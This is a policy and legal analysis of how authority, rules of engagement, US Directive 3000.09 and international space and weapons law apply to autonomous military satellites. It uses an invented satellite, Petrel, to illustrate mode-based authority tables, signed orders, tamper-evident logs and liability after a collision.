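Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how a force may act, come in layers. Standing rules apply at all times, including peacetime, and centre on self-defence. A unit's commander has the authority and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or hostile intent without first asking permission, as long as the response is necessary and proportionate.

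Supplemental measures adapt the standing rules to a mission. Some permit a particular weapon, target or tactic, and others restrict what a commander could otherwise do. Each permission belongs to a level of command. A junior commander can't grant what a superior has reserved, and the most consequential permissions stay with the defence secretary or the president. Commanders may add restrictions, but *Space Warfighting* (2025), the U.S. Space Force's framework for planners, says that the secretary must be notified, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, if these narrow rules the secretary has approved. *Space Warfighting* also warns that excessive restriction may lead Guardians, as the Space Force calls its members, to rely on ever more oversight and hesitate to act.

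Self-defence is hard to apply to a satellite, because the unit with the right to defend itself is a crew on the ground that may be in no danger. When Petrel autonomously moves away from an intruder, it carries out an order that its commander gave earlier, and the commander answers for the result. The framework allows active defence once a hostile act or hostile intent has been determined and "an appropriate authority" has authorised the defence. It doesn't specify which level of command that is, or whether software may make the determination.

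### Loading the rules in advance

An order that a person could interpret has to be spelled out in full for software. For example, an order might allow Petrel to change its speed by up to 0.5 metres per second in total if it misses a scheduled contact and an object within 50 kilometres is closing. Petrel would have to stay clear of other traffic, and the permission would expire at 06:00 on Friday. The order should also name the officer who gave it.

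Distances, fuel limits, forbidden targets and expiry times translate well into software, but necessity and proportionality do not. Engineers can cap the power and length of a jamming burst, but a cap that is proportionate against one satellite may be excessive against another that relays emergency calls.

Governments also change their rules during a crisis, and Petrel receives a change only at its next contact. The navy loses an opportunity if a new permission arrives late, but a late restriction may leave Petrel using force that its government has just forbidden. Engineers should therefore make the strictest rules the permanent default and load permissions as temporary exceptions. Each order also needs a serial number, so that Petrel can reject an old order that arrives after a newer one.

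### Is choosing a mode a decision to use force?

The authority needed to change a satellite's mode depends on whether the new mode lets the software jam or attack without further approval. If it does, the mode change is the last human decision before the satellite uses force, and the person who makes it needs the authority to approve that force. If each use of force still needs its own approval, the change is like a warship captain sending the crew to battle stations, because the captain still decides later whether to fire.

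Let *L*(*a*) be the level of command that can approve an action *a*. The level needed to enter a mode *m* is then:

*L*(*m*) = the highest *L*(*a*) among the actions that the software may take in *m* without further approval

Separate modes for protection and interference make protection faster and force harder to use by accident. Suppose large evasive burns need a squadron commander's approval and jamming needs the defence minister's. A mode that allows both then needs the minister's approval. If jamming has its own mode, the squadron commander can protect the satellite within minutes, without waiting for the minister.

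Entering a mode also approves responses to events that nobody has seen yet. If the software has a chance *q* of jamming an innocent spacecraft in each encounter, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in *n* encounters is:

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

A 1 percent chance per encounter becomes an 18 percent chance over 20 encounters. If the permission expires after one encounter, the chance stays at 1 percent. The expiry time is therefore part of the decision to permit force.

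The same reasoning applies when software selects the mode. Whoever approves the trigger is then making the decision, and needs the authority for everything the trigger could set off. Otherwise an engineer could, by choosing a threshold, authorise actions that would normally need an admiral's approval.

Purely protective modes permit no force, so a lower level of command can control them. They still need limits, because evasion affects other satellites.

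### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons that act by themselves. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator is watching and could stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although it may track them and choose when to fire.

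The US Defense Department's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and neither did the 2012 version, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting.

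The standard is more exact about when a weapon has to stop. If the weapon can't complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it has to stop or get further input from an operator. A satellite that has lost contact can't get that input, so it would have to stop if it couldn't stay within those limits.

Some autonomous weapons need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defence and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve the weapon before formal development, and the vice chairman and two under secretaries have to approve it again before anyone fields it. The requirement covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so an owner can't avoid the review by keeping the autonomous mode switched off most of the time. Four groups don't need it:

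- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, or vehicles with people aboard, by hitting objects in a sudden or massed attack.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels by hitting objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, in line with a separate policy on non-lethal weapons.

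The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Reviews may be rare in any case. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through one (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review by then, or every one that did had received a waiver.

The testing duties apply even to weapons that skip the review. Engineers have to test each weapon in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The cat-and-mouse simulations would not meet this standard because their pursuers are scripted or recorded. After initial operational testing, a change that creates a new operating state can require more tests of that state. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one state to another, may require new tests of the whole system. If each mode counts as a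 state, adding one would also change the matrix and could mean testing the whole satellite again.

A new network may also need a new senior review. The directive requires one if the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. It doesn't specify how much retraining would require a new review.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, and announced a classified annex on sensitive issues. No new version seems to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.

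### Four cases

The directive covers weapons in space as well as on Earth, and force that is neither lethal nor kinetic. The table shows how it applies to four actions a satellite might take without first requesting approval.

| Case | Does the directive apply? | Does it require senior review? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrel evades another spacecraft | No, if Petrel is unarmed | No | A jammer or other weapon on the same satellite |
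| A satellite jams an attacker in self-defence | Yes | Probably not, because the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic | A risk to life; failure to meet the policy on non-lethal weapons |
| A bodyguard satellite blocks an approach | Unclear if it only sits in the way; yes if it grabs or rams | Probably not, if an operator supervises it | Loss of contact |
| An interceptor destroys a missile or satellite | Yes | Yes, if software selects the target and no exemption applies | An operator who selects every target; a waiver |

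Evasion is the action that militaries have most reason to delegate, and the directive does not cover it for unarmed satellites. This is reasonable for a policy about weapons, but it means that two unarmed satellites could provoke each other in an escalating exchange without either needing a senior review of how it reacts. Whether a satellite counts as unarmed can also depend on which modes its owner has installed, since a software upload might turn one with a strong transmitter into a jammer.

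The exemption for jamming rests on the assumption that non-lethal force won't cause deaths. In one scenario at the Mitchell Institute's workshop, jamming caused an air collision that killed 438 people. The directive wouldn't apply at all to a cyber intrusion with the same effect, because it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

The bodyguard is the hardest case. *Space Warfighting* counts escort, the protection of a friendly spacecraft with "space-to-space capabilities", as active defence, but how the directive applies depends on whether the escort is a weapon. A satellite that only sits between two others may not be a weapon, even if it forces the visitor to turn away or collide. If the bodyguard can ram, the exemption for defending autonomous vehicles could apply, assuming that a satellite counts as a vehicle. The operator would have to be able to stop the engagement before it caused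 unacceptable damage. With one ground station, an operator would be in contact with a bodyguard in Petrel's orbit for at most 12 of every 95 minutes. The directive's test is whether the *design* lets an operator intervene, so a lawyer could argue that gaps in contact don't matter. The bodyguard would then count as supervised even though its operator couldn't intervene for most of each orbit.

An interceptor that guards a staffed base might qualify for the exemption for installations, which does not require the weapon to be at the base. Golden Dome is meant to protect a whole country, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption's wording about "local defense". The system's supervisors would also have very little time to stop a mistaken launch, although they might be able to divert an interceptor already in flight.

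Just Security identifies another weak point in the definition of a specific target group. If an operator sends drones to attack a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it's unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The same problem could arise in orbit if a minister approves jamming one spacecraft and it then releases a smaller one. The safest reading is that the permission covers only the spacecraft the minister named.

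### What space doctrine says about machines

The Space Review asks who has authority when an autonomous spacecraft such as True Anomaly's Jackal decides to approach or intercept another, and says that Space Force Doctrine Document 1 doesn't address the question. The framework *Space Warfighting* raises the question but doesn't answer it. It says that space warfare features highly automated systems that "filter or reduce human decision making", which high speeds, long distances and crowded orbits make necessary. It calls for detailed analysis of how and when people interact with these systems, but its passages on command and rules of engagement don't say which decisions a commander may delegate to software.

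The framework delegates a great deal to people through "mission command", in which a commander explains the aim and subordinates work out how to achieve it, even if they lose contact. Units with offensive tasks normally have considerable freedom to plan and carry them out. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the aim, notice when their orders no longer serve it, and answer for what they do. A learned policy can only maximise the reward its engineers chose, so a commander gives up more control by delegating to a satellite that runs one than by delegating to a human subordinate.

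Other US doctrine is moving towards more machine initiative. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice.

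### Thresholds, locks and logs

The Space Review proposes three remedies. Doctrine would set the thresholds beyond which a satellite may decide for itself, and define who is responsible if it decides wrongly. Designers would build the limits into the hardware from the start. Satellites would keep a tamper-proof log of what they decided while out of contact.

Writing the thresholds into doctrine would at least make a commander, rather than an engineer, responsible for them. But publishing them would save an opponent the work of finding them out. The Space Force could publish the rules and keep the numbers secret. The public and other governments would then know, for example, that no American satellite may jam without a named official's approval, but not the distance at which a satellite starts to evade. An opponent could still estimate that distance from close approaches.

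A hardware lock is the strongest of the three, because a learned policy can't bypass a missing electrical connection. A jammer's power supply could stay disconnected until a small separate circuit receives a valid order with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The circuit would check the signature, serial number and expiry time, and disconnect the power again when the order expired. It could require signatures from two officers. However, engineers can't repair or redesign the circuit after launch, and an opponent who jams the link can keep it locked. Staying locked by mistake is better than unlocking by mistake for a weapon, but it would be worse for evasion, so thrusters shouldn't have this kind of lock.

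Logs are cheap by comparison. A controller like InnoCube's takes in 39 numbers a second and puts out three. At 4 bytes per number, an 83-minute gap in contact would fill about 0.84 megabytes, and with the exact network file, engineers could replay the inputs and check that they produce the recorded decision. If the policy acts partly at random, the log also has to include the random numbers. To reveal tampering, each entry *eᵢ* can carry a fingerprint *hᵢ* that depends on the previous one:

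*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

*H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short number that changes unpredictably if a single character changes. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change. An intruder who controlled the computer could do that, so Petrel should send its latest fingerprint to the ground at every contact. Ground staff could then detect any change to earlier entries.

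A log can't undo a mistake, so its value depends on what went wrong. If Petrel wastes fuel on a false alarm, operators can review the log the next day and correct the threshold before another false alarm. If it jams the wrong satellite, the review can support an apology and perhaps compensation. If an interceptor destroys a peaceful rocket, the log only helps to assign blame, and the government that owned the rocket may not believe a record produced by the other side. A destroyed satellite may leave no log. Deferred accountability is therefore a reasonable condition for letting software evade, but it is a poor substitute for approval before an attack.

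CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recommends limits on autonomy in orbit, rigorous test procedures to make the AI transparent and auditable, and upgradable satellites with enough computing power on board. It also highlights explanation tools such as LIME, which varies the inputs around one decision and fits a simple formula to show which inputs mattered most. This could help an auditor see whether distance or radio noise set off an alarm, although the formula only approximates the network.

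Each upload to an upgradeable satellite can invalidate an earlier approval. Owners could have some policies tested and approved before a crisis and keep them in reserve.

### Who checks the programmes?

Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, assess a presidential memorandum that makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for military AI. Most checks on an adaptive satellite would therefore come from inside the Pentagon. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing, including tests of systems that are changed when already in use. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

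In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would give the same office more duties. The draft is not binding unless Congress passes it. It would write the human-judgment standard and the review process into law, making them harder for a future secretary to weaken. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them, fail-safe manual control and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would record failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

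Manual control is the hardest of these requirements for a satellite to meet, since nobody can take over during a gap in contact. The repository might help more. One navy will see few real encounters, but the records of many satellites could show that a policy often reacts to harmless approaches.

The same bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to conduct operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An organisation under pressure to field weapons quickly would then also judge whether they work. The Pentagon is already planning a similar Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together its drone programmes and start work by October 2027. According to a memo quoted in Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous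 Warfare Command*, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. Vincent doesn't discuss satellites, but the memo shows that Pentagon leaders expect to go ahead with or without new legislation.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, asked officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the department's guidelines for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still,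 monitoring after deployment matters particularly for a satellite whose opponents keep changing their tactics.

Secrecy weakens these checks. Members of Congress and auditors with security clearances can examine a classified satellite, but they can't easily ask independent engineers whether its tests make sense. Outsiders can't tell whether a weapon passed the senior review, qualified for an exemption or received a waiver. Even the revised targeting doctrine, which is unclassified, isn't public, and reporters learned of the change only after the Pentagon had approved it. The Pentagon could publish the yearly number of reviews, waivers and unintended engagements without revealing what any satellite can do.

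### Other governments

Other countries' public policies are no more specific. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as vague as the American one. In 2021 France's defence ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under human command. NATO's 2021 AI strategy says people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

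China has said it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. One criterion is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Russia has resisted new rules and argues that existing law is sufficient. Both positions concern weapons in general and don't specify which Chinese or Russian official, if any, would have to approve a satellite's change of mode.

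### An authority table for Petrel

The table sets out one possible scheme for Petrel, assuming its navy has added a jammer. The scheme splits the earlier conflict mode into one mode that only protects and another that permits interference.

| Mode | What the software may do alone | Who may enter it | When it lapses | Extra records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Close a shutter, switch receiver, record and report | Duty officer | No limit | Alarms and protective steps |
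| Crisis | The same, plus evasion up to 0.5 m/s in total | Duty officer; or the software, if Petrel misses a contact and detects an object closing in | After 24 hours; if the software entered it, at the next contact unless the officer confirms | Tracking data and every burn |
| Conflict: protection | The same, plus earlier and larger burns and radio silence | Squadron commander | After three days, then back to crisis | The same, plus each contact Petrel skipped |
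| Conflict: interference | The same, plus jamming one named spacecraft, with caps on power and duration | Defence minister, or a commander the minister has named, after legal advice | After one orbit, without automatic renewal | The target, the evidence for its identity, and the start and end of each burst |

In every mode, Petrel records the time, the name of whoever authorised the mode, the serial number of the order and the fingerprint of the active network. The software can never enter either conflict mode by itself, whatever it detects and however long it has been out of contact. When permission to interfere ends, Petrel returns to protection mode if its permission for that mode is still valid, and to crisis mode if it isn't. Petrel has no attack mode because it carries nothing that could destroy another spacecraft.

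Under the American definitions, Petrel's jammer would be a semi-autonomous weapon because the scheme requires the minister to name the target. It would become an autonomous weapon if it had a mode that let the software jam any spacecraft that came too close.

Suppose the minister approves jamming at 10:00, just as Petrel leaves the range of its only ground station. The permission lasts until 11:35, and the next contact begins at 11:23 at the earliest. If analysts discover at 10:05 that the other spacecraft is a harmless inspector with a broken radio, nobody can withdraw the permission for another 78 minutes. The navy could limit the permission to the few minutes when it expects the two spacecraft to meet, or send the cancellation through a relay satellite. If it can do neither, the minister has to decide at 10:00 as if the permission could not be withdrawn.

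## What does international law require?

No treaty in force has rules specifically for satellites that choose their own actions. The general rules on space, the use of force and war still bind the governments that own or license them, so a navy can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that a neural network chose the action. But a country that loses a satellite in a collision has to prove that somebody was at fault, and the other government will probably hold most of the evidence.

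### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds more than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Article VI makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of companies, which it must authorise and continuously supervise. The swarm of bodyguard satellites that Shield Space proposes would therefore need British supervision, and it is hard to see how a regulator could supervise a swarm that keeps fighting after losing contact.

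Article IX requires "due regard" for the interests of other countries. The treaty doesn't define the phrase, but for Petrel, the invented radar satellite, it probably means at least checking each burn against current traffic. A government must also consult others before any planned activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with their peaceful use of space. Petrel can't consult anyone during a gap in contact, but its navy plans the modes months ahead, so the duty probably arises when the navy approves a mode that would foreseeably disturb others. Governments have largely ignored the duty to consult. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites without first consulting anyone, and left thousands of fragments in orbit.

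Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional weapons, lasers or jammers. So if the orbital weapons that the United States disclosed in September 2026 are conventional, placing them in orbit is not in itself illegal.

*The Woomera Manual* (2024), by an international group of legal experts, applies existing law to military space operations in peacetime, periods of tension and armed conflict, which are much like Petrel's modes. It isn't binding, and countries have done too little in space to settle every point. For example, lawyers disagree about how far the duties of due regard and consultation apply between countries at war. The duties towards neutral countries are much clearer.

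### Liability and fault

The Liability Convention of 1972 sets two standards of liability. If a spacecraft causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state pays regardless of fault. If it damages another country's spacecraft, the launching state pays only if the damage was its own fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible". A launching state is any country that launches the spacecraft, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several launching states.

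The convention doesn't define fault, and no tribunal has applied the standard to a collision in orbit. The best-known claim concerned damage on the ground. Canada sought compensation after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over its territory in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. When a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009, neither government is known to have made a claim.

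A neural network isn't a person, so the claimant has to look for fault in what people did. An engineer may have left other traffic out of the simulator, a crew may have uploaded old tracking data, or a commander may have chosen a mode that nobody had tested properly. A tribunal would probably compare their conduct with that of a careful operator. The UN's voluntary 2019 guidelines on the sustainable use of space already call on operators to check for possible collisions throughout controlled flight.

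American accident law has a formula that shows what a claimant might argue. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an accident without and with it, and *L* is the loss an accident would cause. Suppose an up-to-date list of traffic reduces the chance that a burn ends in a collision from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and the other satellite is worth $100 million. The list then prevents an expected loss of $9,900 per burn. If uploading it costs less than that, failing to upload it is hard to excuse. An international tribunal wouldn't have to use this formula.

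The better view is that choosing to fly an unpredictable system near other people's satellites can be a fault, even if the owner argues that nobody could have foreseen what the network would do. If a tribunal accepted that defence, the victim would bear the loss whenever a policy was hard enough to understand, and owners would have a reason not to investigate their networks closely. The argument for fault is weaker if the owner tested the policy thoroughly and an unusual failure still occurred.

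### Petrel hits a bystander

Suppose Petrel is in its crisis mode and has missed a scheduled contact when a foreign inspection satellite closes to 40 kilometres. The inspection satellite is harmless, but Petrel's software classifies it as a threat and increases Petrel's forward speed by 0.4 metres per second, which is within its allowance. An orbit and a half later, Petrel is about 10 kilometres behind its predicted position and hits Heron, a commercial weather satellite that a third country licensed and launched. Petrel's onboard list of traffic is three days old and still shows Heron on its previous orbit. Petrel was launched from a fourth country's spaceport.

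| Question | Likely answer | Main evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose act was the burn? | The navy's country; Petrel is a military satellite | Registration and tracking records | Mostly public |
| Did that country show due regard? | Doubtful, because the traffic list was old | The list and the rules for updating it | The navy |
| Who may have to pay? | The navy's country, and the country that provided the spaceport | Launch records | Mostly public |
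| Did the burn cause the collision? | Yes, if Petrel's original path was clear | Tracking before and after the burn | Several countries and companies |
| Was somebody at fault? | Probably, if the navy could easily have sent a newer list | Test reports, orders, the network, the log | The navy |
| How much is due? | Heron's value; lost income is disputed | Insurance and sales records | Heron's owner |

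Misjudging the inspector matters less to Heron's country than it might seem. Even if the inspector had been about to attack, Petrel's owner would still have had to take reasonable care to avoid a bystander. If the traffic list had been current and Heron had moved an hour earlier without telling anybody, the navy would have a good defence even though its threat assessment was wrong.

Heron's country could hardly recover money from the inspector's owner, because the inspector touched nothing. Heron's country would have to show that the unannounced approach was careless and caused the collision, and the inspector's owner would reply that Petrel's own software caused the manoeuvre. A claim against the spaceport country would be easier, since countries that jointly launch a satellite can each be liable for the full amount. The spaceport country could then try to recover the money from the navy's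 country. A country that sells launches to foreign militaries therefore has a financial reason to ask how their satellites choose manoeuvres.

Proving fault is the hardest step. Under the convention, the navy doesn't have to hand over its network or its test reports, and the collision has probably destroyed the log from the decisive orbit. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the area. Heron's country could make the same argument about the navy's control of its software records, although no court has accepted it for a satellite.

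Heron's country normally has a year to present its claim. If a further year of negotiation fails, either side can request a three-person commission. The commission's award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound by it. The most likely outcome is therefore a settlement without admission of fault. The navy would be in a stronger position if it had kept copies of the exact network, its test results and every uploaded traffic list on the ground.

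### When does an act in orbit count as force?

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between countries, and the Outer Space Treaty confirms that the Charter applies in space. A country may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force, which would set a lower threshold for a forceful response.

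Destroying another country's satellite is almost certainly a use of force, and many governments would treat it as an armed attack. Moving a satellite out of the way is neither a use of force nor an armed attack. Brief jamming usually falls below both thresholds, but jamming that makes an aircraft crash might not. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, also prohibits harmful interference, although its rules give military radio systems considerable freedom.

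Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if nothing milder would work, so it will rarely be necessary when the satellite could have moved away. Proportionate force is no more than the defender needs to stop the attack. Software can calculate whether a burn would avoid a collision, but not whether a call to the other government would have ended the approach.

The Charter doesn't require a human to make the assessment. The facts must justify the force, and the country that used it has to prove them. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the court found that the United States hadn't proved Iran was responsible for the attacks to which the United States was responding. It also held that necessity is an objective test that leaves no room for discretion. A high threat score is therefore evidence at best, and very poor evidence if only one in a hundred of the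 detector's alarms is correct.

Some lawyers would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The United States called the shooting self-defence and later paid $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without accepting legal responsibility. The case shows that putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee a correct assessment, and that a government can pay for a mistake without settling the legal question.

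A country may answer an unlawful act with countermeasures, which are responses short of force that would otherwise be unlawful. For example, a country whose satellite has been jammed might be allowed to jam a satellite belonging to the country responsible. According to the UN's International Law Commission, a country takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if it was wrong about who broke the law, it has broken the law itself. It also normally has to ask the other side to stop first, and automatic retaliation skips that step.

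### Attacks on satellites in wartime

In an armed conflict, the law of war allows attacks on military objectives but not on civilian objects. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction or capture would bring a definite military advantage. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but accepts many of its basic rules as customary law.

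A commercial satellite can become a lawful target because of how it is used. ICEYE-X36 might qualify if it is supplying Ukraine with military intelligence, even though other customers may use it to monitor floods. A satellite's sensors can detect another satellite's shape and orbit, but not who its customers are, so targeting software would have to rely on intelligence from people on the ground, which might be out of date.

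The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends that a treaty restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. In orbit, this would allow autonomous attacks on purely military satellites but rule them out for most commercial satellites, regardless of how customers use their images. A commander could still order an attack on a commercial satellite. Of the current proposals for autonomous weapons, this one would probably do the most to protect shared satellites.

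An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a service counts as harm if nothing breaks and nobody is hurt. An attack that disables a navigation satellite, for example, may disrupt ambulances and power grids long before anybody can trace an injury to it.

Debris is easier to classify, because it damages things physically and attackers know that it will form. Suppose an attack leaves 1,500 fragments in orbit for ten years, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of hitting a working satellite. The chance of at least one such collision is:

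1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

An attacker's software that plans only a few minutes ahead would count this risk as zero, so the people who set its limits have to account for it. The risk is also a strong reason to use methods that leave the target intact.

Attackers also have to take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Because of the gaps in contact, a commander would have to limit the attack to a time and target for which a change in the target's status is very unlikely. The protocol also requires a legal review of each new weapon. An upload that lets an existing satellite select its own targets should trigger another review, because the earlier one would have assessed a different weapon.

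### Ban the weapons or regulate the behaviour?

Russia and China have proposed a treaty that would ban weapons in space. India told a committee of the UN General Assembly in October 2026 that the draft was a constructive basis for talks, but that any treaty had to be verifiable. In India's view, voluntary measures can complement a binding treaty but can't replace it. The United States and several allies object that the draft lacks effective verification and doesn't cover ground-launched missiles, according to News India Times' *At UNGA, India reaffirms support for a legally binding treaty* (2026). The day after India's statement, Russia proposed national and international legal commitments not to place any weapons in space, according to *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026) by the state news agency RIA Novosti.

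The United States and its allies have favoured norms of responsible behaviour, which concern what a spacecraft does instead of what it carries. Countries can agree on norms faster than on a treaty, but they can also abandon them more easily. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on others to do the same.

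For adaptive satellites, rules on behaviour have a practical advantage over bans on equipment. A satellite can use the same thruster to inspect, evade or ram, so a list of forbidden equipment would miss much of the danger. A ban on weapons, for example, wouldn't have covered Petrel before its navy added a jammer, even though Petrel could already alarm the operators of nearby satellites or hit Heron.

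A UN working group is trying to combine the two approaches. It replaced two rival groups created by the General Assembly, one for each approach. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, after which the group should have recommendations. The first session got stuck in old arguments, according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025). The Secure World Foundation said the second made cautious progress but did not discuss key threats.

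States put forward more specific ideas at the third session, in July 2026. Canada and Pakistan presented papers at an event described in *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026) by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna. The Philippines called for due regard, protection of the space services that civilians and aid workers use, and restraint in activities that could interfere with others, according to its space agency, PhilSA (2026). All of these would apply to an adaptive satellite like any other, but they don't address how its software should behave.

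### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that works by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a future instrument. The group's chair lists them in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting: a description of the weapons, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Users must also be able to understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

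That last point matters most for learned policies, because a commander who can't predict how a network will treat an unfamiliar spacecraft would struggle to meet it. Earlier drafts had gone further. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints at the start of 2026 that agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. Austria said in September that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute.

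Most countries want to turn these elements into law. On 29 October, 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted to move to negotiations, and nine abstained. The five that voted against were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each country to decide how people control its weapons.

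The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to prepare an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Since the CCW works by consensus, the United States, Russia, Israel or Belarus could still block a binding text, but North Korea couldn't because it isn't a party to the convention.

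In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee also approved two broader resolutions, one on military AI by 166 votes to 5, and another on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The second is relevant to missile-warning satellites, which send data to those systems. Such resolutions put political pressure on governments but create no legal duties.

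### Would any of this cover Petrel?

None of these texts sets rules specifically for autonomous spacecraft. The closest is the CCW experts' draft description of an autonomous weapon in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An interceptor that chose its own target could fit this description in orbit as well as on the ground.

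A protocol on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would not cover Petrel's evasion, because evasion engages no target. It might not cover Petrel's jammer either, since the CCW talks concern lethal weapons and the jammer's target would be an uncrewed machine. The CCW also applies mainly during armed conflict, so a protocol under it might have no effect on a satellite in its peace or crisis mode, when a mistake could start a conflict. The UN working group on space is the more natural place for rules on those modes.

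### How could countries check each other's software?

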